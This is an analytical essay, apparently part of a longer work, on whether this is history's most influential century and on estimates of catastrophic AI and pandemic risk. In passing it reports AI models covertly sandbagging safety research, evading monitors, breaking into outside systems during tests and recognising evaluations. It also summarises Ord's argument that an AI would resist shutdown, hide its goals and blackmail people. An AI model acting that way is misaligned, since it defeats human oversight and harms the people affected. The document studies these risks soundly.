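Still, MacAskill's reasoning about growth produces a similar probability. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential century is one of the hundred around now, and each of them is equally likely, this century also gets 1 in 1,000. In 2019, he put the probability of the hinge hypothesis between 0.1% and 1%. The two therefore roughly agree on the probability that the general facts support. Karnofsky says his figure is still about a hundred times lower than the probability he defends, and he relies on arguments about AI to make up the difference. He can't also use our early position in history, because the 1 in 1,000 already takes it into account.

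### Do the trends single out this century?

MacAskill's main objection is that fast growth and life on one planet make the next few millennia special, but not this century in particular. People in 2300 may well still live on Earth in a growing economy.

His objection is right if growth continues at a steady 2%. The economy would then grow for about 78 more centuries before it reached one present-day world economy per atom, and each century would contain the same number of doublings. Even if the most influential century were certain to fall in this period, and every doubling were equally likely to produce the critical invention, the chance that it is this century would be only about 1.3%.

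But growth may not be steady. At 30% a year, the economy would reach the same limit in about 590 years, and at 100% a year, in about 220. If growth keeps accelerating, as it does on Roodman's curve, most of the growth up to that limit could happen this century.

A slowdown would also make this century stand out. If growth stops around 2100, the age of fast growth will have lasted about three and a half centuries, and ours will be the last. MacAskill uses the slowdown to argue that people may remain on one planet for a very long time, but a slowdown would also make centuries of rapid invention rarer. That rarity would not necessarily make ours pivotal, since growth might stop before anyone invents the critical technology.

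MacAskill's point is harder to rebut when it comes to humanity living on a single planet. Unless people settle space soon, they will share one planet and communicate quickly for the next few centuries, as they do now.

### Forecasting AI from how long people have tried

The short history of AI research bears more directly on the coming decades. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) describes an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. Once a year, this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign to AGI arriving by a given date.

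Laplace's rule of succession provides a first answer. After 64 years without success, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 20%. But the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. Ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast, so Davidson generalises the rule by letting the forecaster choose four inputs:

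- The trial is the unit of effort that might produce AGI, such as a year.
- The start date determines how many trials have already failed.
- The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first trial succeeds.
- The number of "virtual successes" controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

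1 / (N + n/v)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the chance of success starts at 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1 in 200 if the prior assumes one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 if it assumes ten. Davidson mostly uses one virtual success.

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson estimates it using several reference classes. One consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has explicitly tried to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. Other classes include famous mathematical conjectures and inventions that transformed work and society. He settles on 1 in 300 per year, with a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but calls all the arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

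With 1 in 300 and one virtual success, the chance for the year after 64 failures is 1 in 364. The chance of getting through the next 16 years without AGI is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 96%

which leaves about a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

### Counting researchers and computing power

Counting each calendar year as one trial ignores how many people work on AI. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, gets the same forecast as it does with calendar years. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so more trials fit into each year and the chance by 2036 rises to 8%.

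He also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run, the process in which an AI system learns from data. He starts from the computing power a dollar could buy in 1956 and ends with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Computing became about 100 billion times cheaper over that period. This version gives a central estimate of 15%, partly because he gives half the weight to models that start counting much later than 1956 and so include few past failures.

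| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |
| Davidson's combined estimate | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The combined central estimate starts with 30% weight on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusts these weights for the failures so far. It gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. If the count starts in ancient times, the calendar-year estimate for 2036 still stays between 1% and 7%. Davidson gives less weight to years with small populations or slow growth, so all the years before 1956 add only a few hundred trials.

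Davidson's most useful result is that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was only weak evidence that it wouldn't arrive soon. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have thought, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* treats the 20% as a starting point that more detailed evidence should change. AGI could arrive without settling the future, so the 20% is not itself the probability that this century is pivotal. If there were a one in four chance that AGI's arrival would make this the most important century, the result would be 5%, 50 times higher than Karnofsky's 1 in 1,000. The gap comes largely from the reference class, since Davidson counts the years people have spent trying to build AGI, while Karnofsky's calculation covers every century in which a galactic civilisation might begin.

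### What has changed since 2021

If 2026 ends without AGI by Davidson's definition, his calendar-year model will include six more failures, which barely change its estimates. The chance of AGI in the next year falls from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, and the chance by 2100 falls from about 18% to 17%.

Computing power has changed much more. Davidson's cautious scenario had the largest training run costing $100 million by 2036, and his aggressive one $100 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending passed the cautious figure 13 years early. One of Davidson's central settings gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 in the cautious scenario and 13% in the aggressive one. In both scenarios, each tenfold increase in computing power adds about two percentage points to the probability. The early growth in spending was therefore a reason to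 move towards the higher figure.

That reason weakens as the growth happens without producing AGI, because each 1% increase then counts as another failed trial. If the largest training runs now use a thousand times as much computing power as GPT-3 did, the remaining growth in the aggressive scenario would give only about a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 on the same settings.

AI has improved enormously over the past five years, but Davidson's method records only whether AGI exists, so it counts each of those years as a failure, just as if nothing had improved. In 2021, he thought that ignoring partial progress made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. It now probably makes them too low. He also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, but these don't take account of how many are complete. To use that information, a forecaster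 has to take the inside view and look at what the systems can do.

### Influence that rises with knowledge

MacAskill's inductive argument is meant to count against the hinge hypothesis whatever prior someone starts with. He argues that people's influence has been rising, mainly because they have gained knowledge and better opportunities. Both should keep improving, so the people who inherit our resources should be able to do more good with them than we can.

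MacAskill's main comparison is with an educated European in 1600, who would have believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. This person could have done nothing about an asteroid and would have accepted slavery as natural. We would surely prefer that they had passed their money on to us. MacAskill thinks a comparison with 1970 gives the same result, though less clearly. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value possible future lives, became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984.

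People still don't know how likely civilisation would be to recover from a collapse, how to forecast more than a few years ahead, or how to weigh tiny chances of enormous value. Discoveries about any of these could change what an altruist should do.

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* distinguishes knowledge of science and society from changes in values. Better knowledge helps almost anyone who wants to affect the future. A change in values is a reason to save resources for later generations only if we expect their values to be better. For example, Victorians who simply wanted Victorian values to prevail would have been unwise to leave their money to us, because we have rejected many of those values.

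Mogensen finds the claim of rising influence surprising, because earlier people can affect everyone who comes after them. Much of what people did in 1600 shaped the knowledge and goals of people today, and the comparison leaves this influence out only if it counts as investment rather than direct spending. He also points out that if we have more influence than everyone before us, we are already in an unusual position, which is unlikely under MacAskill's random draw. This objection would be weaker if influence had risen steadily, since every generation would then have been the most influential so far. But MacAskill mostly compares past times with the present, and says little about whether people in 1600 had more influence than people in 1200.

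Even a steady rise would not by itself justify saving, because the choice depends on whether spending or investing does more good. If both had always done equal and rising amounts of good, as Mogensen supposes, a donor today would gain nothing by waiting.

### Was 1960 a better time to act?

Shulman disputes the history. In the comments on the 2019 post, he pointed out that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other computing pioneers had discussed the possibility of AGI, and that scientists had worried about engineered plagues since the early 20th century. An altruist looking for threats to humanity in 1960 could have found both, at a time when almost nobody else was working on them. The founders of a field can do far more than people who later make it 1% larger, so Shulman thought 1960 might well have been a much better time than today to start reducing these risks.

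MacAskill conceded that his claim about past ignorance had been too strong and was probably wrong. But he was not sure he would have picked out AI in the 1950s. He noted that a group of idealistic futurists in the 1980s had concentrated on nanotechnology, which turned out to be less important. He also expected future altruists to discover fields that nobody had worked on. Shulman argues convincingly that crowding lowers the value of an extra dollar even as knowledge grows. His argument is less convincing about 1960 as a whole, because we know with hindsight which of the period's many worries to pick.

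Shulman also expected influence to fall eventually, because extinction or lock-in may happen before later centuries arrive. Ord gave the same reason for favouring early centuries. Better knowledge in the distant future would have to be enormously valuable to make up for this risk.

Shlegeris accepts that influence is probably rising now, but he doubts that it can rise for long, because much of today's influence comes from the chance to reduce existential risk. That risk has to fall close to zero if humanity is to have a very long future. MacAskill also expects the rise to end. He thinks that learning will slow, and may have been slowing for 50 years already, and that the drawbacks of delay will at some point outweigh the benefits. Neither can tell from the trend when influence will peak, since influence that has risen since 1600 could peak in 2050 or in 2500.

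Shlegeris thinks the year someone builds the first superintelligence will probably be more influential than the present one. The most important decade may therefore be ahead, even if this is the most important century. That would be a reason to spend the next few years training researchers who can work on AI safety when it matters most, but not a reason to build a fund for a pivotal period thousands of years away.

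## Estimates built from particular technologies

Davidson's models are based on counts of years, researchers and computing power, but leave out what AI would do once built, which an inside-view estimate depends on. The forecaster describes how a technology could end or settle humanity's future, splits that account into steps, estimates the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiplies the probabilities. Toby Ord, Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky made the best-known estimates of this kind in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. Later events have tested some of their judgements but provided little evidence about others.

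### Ord's one in six

Ord's figure covers the hundred years after *The Precipice* came out in 2020. He reached it by estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe from each danger separately:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
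| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All other natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 |

If these dangers are independent, the chance that at least one of them occurs is about 18%, close to 1 in 6. Removing AI lowers it to about 1 in 11, and also removing engineered pandemics and the "unforeseen" and "other" rows lowers it to about 1 in 300. The estimate for natural disasters, which has the best evidence behind it, makes almost no difference to the total.

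For AI, Ord began with what he took to be the field's view, that there is about an even chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. Combined with a 1 in 10 overall chance of catastrophe, this implies a 1 in 5 chance that such AI leads to catastrophe if it arrives.

The 1 in 5 estimate rests on an argument, not a count of cases. In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the book, Ord describes agents that learn by trying to earn reward. Nobody knows how to write all human values into a reward. A capable agent would also get less reward if someone switched it off, so it would have reason to prevent that, gather resources and hide its intentions until people could no longer resist. It would not need robots, because it could copy itself onto insecure computers around the world, steal money, and then pay or blackmail people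 to act for it.

Ord also cites a 2016 survey in which half of the AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad long-term outcome from AGI at 5% or more. Replacing the 1 in 5 with 5% lowers the AI row from 1 in 10 to 1 in 40. Ord's total therefore depends mainly on how far he trusts the argument about losing control. He warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Applying that range to the AI estimate alone would put the total anywhere from about 12% to 36%.

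In *Critical review of The Precipice* (2020), James Fodor complains that Ord never shows how he derived his numbers. Ord wrote that they "aren't simply an encapsulation" of the arguments in his chapters, because he knew more than he could fit into them. That may be true, but a critic who gets 1 in 100 still can't find the step where their reasoning differs from Ord's.

Ord revisited his risk estimates in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new numbers because none had changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were well below the worst scenario and scientists had ruled out some of the most extreme warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen with the war in Ukraine. For AI, he saw changes in both directions. The leading systems now learned from human writing, which gave them plenty of information about human values, and they were not inherently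 agents like the game-playing systems he had in mind in 2020. But the world's largest companies had begun to race each other.

In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range ran from about three years to more than a hundred. This is a forecast of when AI arrives, so it doesn't replace the 1 in 10, but it makes arrival within Ord's hundred years much more likely than the even chance he started from. If the chance of arrival were 80% and the 1 in 5 stayed the same, the AI row would rise to 16%.

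### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set out every step of his estimate. He considered one kind of disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. The whole sequence has to happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
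|---|---|
| 1. Developers can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, carries out plans, and understands what power over people would gain it | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3. Versions that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed versions that still look worth using | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
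| 5. The problem grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

He based the first number on his forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion. He based the second on how useful planning is for the work people want AI to do, leaving a 20% chance that collections of narrow systems would do that work instead.

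Carlsmith found premise 3 the hardest to judge. Developers pick systems that behave well on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding what those systems aim at, which makes a fully safe system very hard to build. But a system only has to behave safely in the situations it encounters. Testing should also expose many flaws, unless the system deceives its testers. He also noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress.

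Carlsmith assigned 65% to premise 4 because developers differ so much in caution. Once a flawed system looks useful, the least careful will probably use it and put pressure on the rest. But he also expected smaller failures to serve as warnings first. He assigned only 40% to premise 5 because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from humanity losing control of its future. Society might fix the problem in time, but it might not if AI improves too fast or if the safer systems can't compete with the dangerous ones. Carlsmith said he had not thought very much about premise 6.

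Halving any of the six probabilities would halve the estimate, but some have more room to rise than others. Making premise 6 certain would barely change the estimate, while making either premise 3 or premise 5 alone certain would raise it from 5% to 13%. The estimate therefore depends most on whether people can keep these systems under control, both before and after release.

Carlsmith got estimates from 1% to 40% by using low or high values throughout, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also said that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, and that very specific visions of the future tend to be wrong. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

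When he announced his move to the AI company Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he gave the technology a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. This estimate is broader than the 2021 one because it has no deadline and is not limited to AI that seeks power. Readers asked whether owning shares in Anthropic would bias his judgement about risk. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but planned to accept the shares for the time being.

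### Karnofsky's three steps

Karnofsky was estimating something else, the chance that AI makes this the most important century. His chain is short:

- There is about a two in three chance that someone develops PASTA, AI able to automate scientific and technological progress, by 2100.
- If so, there is at least an even chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events.
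- If that happens, there is at least an even chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable civilisation across the galaxy for billions of years.

The product is at least one in six, or about 17%. Stopping after the second step gives at least one in three. His range of 15% to 30% roughly spans these two results, which fits his remark that the range covers the most important century "in one sense or another".

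The three steps have very unequal support. The two-in-three estimate rests on a comparison between computers and brains, summarised in Cold Takes. In 2021, no AI model performed even 1% as many computations as a human brain, but by 2100 developers would be able to afford enormous models, and perhaps as much computation as all animal brains have performed in evolutionary history. Karnofsky checked the result against a survey of AI researchers and several outside views, including the complaint that people have always overhyped AI. He concluded that expectations were probably too high from 1956 to 1973, but that this one episode was a poor reason to dismiss careful estimates now.

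The two 50% estimates have no comparable research behind them. They rest on a scenario in which AI takes over discovery, and digital people or misaligned AI soon outnumber or outmatch everyone else. If PASTA were certain, the product would rise only from 17% to 25%. If PASTA's probability stayed the same but each of the later steps had a 20% chance, the product would fall below 3%. Most of the possible disagreement is therefore about what happens after the AI exists.

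Karnofsky has since said more about control than about timing. In an interview quoted in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said that if he ran an AI company, he would stop if a system could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, but no particular level of capability would be enough by itself. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve.

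### The premises in late 2026

Five years after Carlsmith wrote, his first two premises look close to settled. In his July interview, Ord was impressed that AI had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But he said AI had not shown that it could come up with rare creative ideas or make strategic research choices, such as which experiments to run.

Both doubts are weaker now. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, and used computing power 2.3 times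 as efficiently as the best human attempt on each. But the record is uneven. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one, and they achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain.

Ord's remark in 2024 that language models are not agents also offers little reassurance now. Developers have turned them into agents because agents are so useful, as premise 2 predicted. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving a program of 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

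Evidence about control is harder to interpret. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without saying so, did worse work on some tasks when they were framed as safety research, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

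These cases support premise 3, because in each one a developer was using a valuable system without having first detected its flaw. They are far from what premise 4 describes, because nothing in them suggests a bid for lasting power and the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars.

They are also the kind of warning Carlsmith hoped for, and companies have responded to some of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes pausing the training of its most capable models for eleven days after one gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic's models have improved on one measure. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, and its successor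 Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

Such results mean less if a model can recognize a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a form of this ability as a precondition for dangerous power-seeking: AI systems that can distinguish training from use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test.

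If premises 1 and 2 are now certain and nothing else changes, Carlsmith's product rises from 5% to 10%. But premise 3 should probably rise too. He gave it only 40% partly because researchers might have half a century to solve the problem, and powerful systems have arrived much sooner. At 60%, the product would be about 15%. We can't yet tell from the evidence whether premise 5 should be 40% or 4%, because nobody has had to recover from a failure on the scale of premise 4.

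Other recent estimates are similar to Carlsmith's, though for slightly different outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told CBS News in April 2025 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI taking control from humans. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Neither broke his number into steps, so it is hard to say what new evidence should change it. Hinton, Amodei and Carlsmith have all read the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent investigations would be.

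### Engineered pathogens

Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics rests on a different argument, that the danger grows as more people gain abilities that only experts had before. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the more people who can make a pathogen, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. Accidents add to the risk. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says that pathogens have escaped from laboratories far more often than people realise, and that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid-19 began that way.

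Fodor broke the same danger into five steps. A pathogen able to cause extinction must be possible (1%), someone must be able to make it within a century (10%), someone must actually make and release it (20%), public health measures must fail in every major country (10%), and medicine must fail too (10%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 2 in a million, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's figure.

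The 1% affects the estimate most, and Fodor gives reasons for it. If about 7,000 people are enough to keep the species going, a pathogen has to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to cause extinction. Ebola, the deadliest he knew of that spreads easily between people, kills about 90% of those it infects. Lethality can also limit spread, since a pathogen that kills nearly everybody will probably make them ill quickly, which makes them easier to isolate. In one experiment, researchers altered a bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, and none of the ferrets infected that way died.

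In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists described an organism that might escape those trade-offs. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and viruses that infect bacteria recognise their hosts in the same way, so both might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and persist in soil and water without having to pass from one person to another.

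Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. Adamala and her colleagues thought it was at least a decade away and would take a large investment. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, but the group recommended that nobody make one. If their warning raises Fodor's probability for the first step from 1% to 50%, the product of his probabilities rises to 1 in 10,000. His probabilities for the last two steps would also need to rise, since he had in mind quarantines and vaccines against an ordinary disease. The probability that someone makes and releases the bacterium could fall, because it is difficult to make and the people most likely to make one now oppose it.

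AI could enable more people to make ordinary pathogens, which is the part of this risk that worries Ord. So far the direct evidence is weak. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave some of 153 novices help from AI in a real laboratory. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models used in the study are now more than a year old, and Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that later model as able to give meaningful help with known kinds of weapon, though not with new ones.

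Defences have improved too. According to Ord, no vaccine had been developed in less than ten years before Covid-19, but several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within one. He also hopes that machines that read all the genetic material in waste water will detect new pathogens early, and that filters and ultraviolet light will clean the air whatever the disease. In 2024 he judged that it was unclear whether pandemic risk had risen or fallen overall.

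### How multiplying steps goes wrong

Fodor estimated the risk from AI in the same way as the risk from pandemics. He gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century, then 10% each to its having the power to take over, having a reason to, and keeping control permanently. The product is 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Each 10% seems a fair estimate for something unlikely, but together they imply near certainty that AI will not take control permanently, a much stronger claim than any Fodor argues for at a single step.

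Carlsmith describes two ways that splitting a forecast into steps can make the final probability too low. People struggle to imagine properly that the earlier steps have come true, so they judge the later ones by present conditions. Many are also reluctant to call any step very likely, so each extra step lowers the result, whatever the subject. For example, eight steps at 70% each give a combined probability of less than 6%.

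A small example shows the size of the first mistake. Suppose that controlling AI is either hard or easy, with even odds. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Judged from today, every step looks like 50%, and the product is 12.5%. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, so the second step should get 82% and the third 89%. The correct answer is

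0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36.5%

Similarly, a 10% chance that an AI would keep control seems low if it had already gained both the power and the motive to take over. At 50%, Fodor's total would be five times higher.

Leaving out steps can instead make an estimate too high. A forecaster who goes straight from powerful AI to catastrophe may forget that someone has to deploy the system, that it has to do serious harm, and that everybody has to fail to stop it. Ord's implied 1 in 5 covers all of these conditions in one judgement. Carlsmith's last five premises cover much the same conditions and multiply to about 8%. The estimates might differ because the two men disagree about the facts, or because Ord overlooked a condition that Carlsmith wrote down. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives about 5%, as his full version does. But he had adjusted the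 numbers to be consistent, so the match offers little reassurance.

A chain can also leave out routes to the same result, which makes the total too low. Carlsmith's 5% excludes people who use obedient AI to seize power, systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power, and systems that seek power without meeting all three parts of his first premise. He added a percentage point or two for the last of these and nothing for the others. Two independent routes with a 5% chance each would together give nearly 10%. Mirror bacteria are a route that hardly anyone was discussing when Ord and Fodor disagreed about pandemics in 2020. Ord's row for unforeseen dangers is meant to allow for such discoveries, but he can't break it into steps because the dangers are unknown.

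### Probabilities without a reference class or a theory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they contrast them with estimates that have a firmer basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from data on millions of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an unprecedented asteroid impact from the laws of motion and a survey of the sky. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases to count and no tested theory from which to calculate. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that writing it as a percentage makes it look more exact than it is.

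They add that a good forecasting record on other questions doesn't help much. Someone may be excellent at predicting elections and still be unable to tell a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.01% risk. If no catastrophe happens, both forecasts look almost equally good. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

Carlsmith had already replied to doubts of this kind in 2021, arguing that people who try to influence the future are betting on it, whether or not they write down the odds. Stating a number also helps reveal disagreements, since two people who both call the risk "significant" may differ by a factor of fifty without noticing. Karnofsky adds that some people presumably will live in the most important century. He distrusts any rule of reasoning that would reliably lead those people to conclude that they don't, such as refusing to consider anything without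 an established field of experts.

Ord agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the uncertainty, and says the best short answer to when AGI will arrive is "We don't know". But he thinks this obliges governments to prepare for every date that experts find credible. If some volcanologists say an eruption could come within a year and others say it could be at least ten years away, a town needs both an evacuation plan and earthworks. He also thinks companies imposing an enormous risk on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. On that view, the lack of a reliable probability is more of a problem for the companies than for the people who want to restrain them.

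These replies show that using a rough number can be reasonable, but not that the number is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has shown skill at estimating the final steps. Their objection applies less to the earlier steps, where evidence has begun to accumulate. Davidson found reference classes for how long ambitious technologies take, and laboratories can now count how often a model breaks its rules in a test, which nobody could do in 2021. There are still no cases to count for the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent loss of human control.

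### What each number measures

| Estimate | Event | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020: 1 in 6 | Any existential catastrophe within a hundred years | Catastrophe |
| Carlsmith, 2021: 5%, later over 10% | Permanent loss of power to AI by 2070 | One kind of catastrophe |
| Carlsmith, 2025: 10% or more | AI destroys humanity's future, with no deadline | Catastrophe |
| Fodor, 2020: 1 in 2,000 and 2 in a million | Catastrophe from AI and extinction from an engineered pandemic, within a century | Two kinds of catastrophe |
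| Karnofsky, 2021: at least 33% | Humans as we know them stop being the main force this century | Pivotality for humanity |
| Karnofsky, 2021: at least 17% | The same, and what follows can fill the galaxy | Pivotality for the galaxy |
| Ord, 2026: median of 2038 | Transformative AI arrives | Neither |

Ord's one in six and Karnofsky's 17% are nearly equal only by coincidence. Karnofsky's figure counts good outcomes as well as bad ones, so it could be right even if the chance of catastrophe were tiny. Ord's could be right even if this century is not pivotal, since later centuries could be just as dangerous. If the danger does end soon, this century could be pivotal whether or not the catastrophe happens, so the chance that it is pivotal could be far higher than one in six.

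Karnofsky's chain also leaves out the chance that people alive now can affect the outcome in a direction they can foresee, which his own definition requires. If that chance is 50%, his 17% becomes about 8%. The catastrophe estimates leave it out too. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that his numbers allow for humanity starting to take the risks seriously and would have been substantially higher under business as usual, so he evidently thinks people can remove a good part of the danger. Carlsmith did not estimate how much anyone could lower the risk.

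## How far an argument should move a low starting probability

Ord, Carlsmith and Karnofsky built their estimates from arguments about particular technologies. MacAskill doubts that any such argument is strong enough to make the hinge hypothesis likely, because the starting probability is so low. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior for being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. To raise it to 1 in 10, the odds have to go from 1 to 99,999,999 up to 1 to 9, which takes a Bayes factor of

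99,999,999 ÷ 9 ≈ 11 million

MacAskill rounds this to 10 million and compares it with the factor of about 3 from a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance. Factors from independent trials multiply, so fifteen such trials would be enough to reach 10 million if they all succeeded.

He sees no reason to give the arguments for the time of perils or value lock-in much more weight than one good trial. They are informal, and they mostly concern the future, so there are no data to support them. Few of them extrapolate a trend or rely on a well-understood mechanism, and few outsiders have examined them critically.

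The table shows how different factors change four of the priors from earlier sections. The priors are for somewhat different claims, so the rows illustrate the arithmetic and are not competing estimates of the same probability.

| Prior | Bayes factor of 3 | Bayes factor of 100 | Bayes factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (random draw from a hundred trillion people) | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
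| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill in 2019) | 1 in 33,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 (Karnofsky) | 0.3% | 9% | 91% |
| 5% (Ord, counting people) | 14% | 84% | 99.8% |

### Unlikely claims and fishy ones

People are often right to believe unlikely things. If a dealer shuffles a pack of cards and deals it face up, the chance of getting that exact order is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but you should still believe what you see. If the cards come out in perfect order, with each suit running from two to ace, you should doubt that the dealer shuffled them. A fair shuffle is equally unlikely to produce either order, but an unshuffled pack would easily explain the perfect one. Even if the chance that the dealer forgot to shuffle a new pack was only 1 in 1,000, that is about 10⁶⁵ times the chance of a fair shuffle producing perfect order.

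MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" if some other explanation, itself not wildly improbable, would make the same evidence likely. He thinks the hinge hypothesis is fishy as well as unlikely, because bad reasoning could also make our time seem pivotal. He compares two products:

P(I am reasoning badly) × P(my time seems pivotal, if I am reasoning badly)

P(I am reasoning well) × P(my time seems pivotal, if I am reasoning well)

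He thinks the product is far larger for bad reasoning. If he had concluded that he lived in the 1,047th most influential century, he would have no such reason for suspicion.

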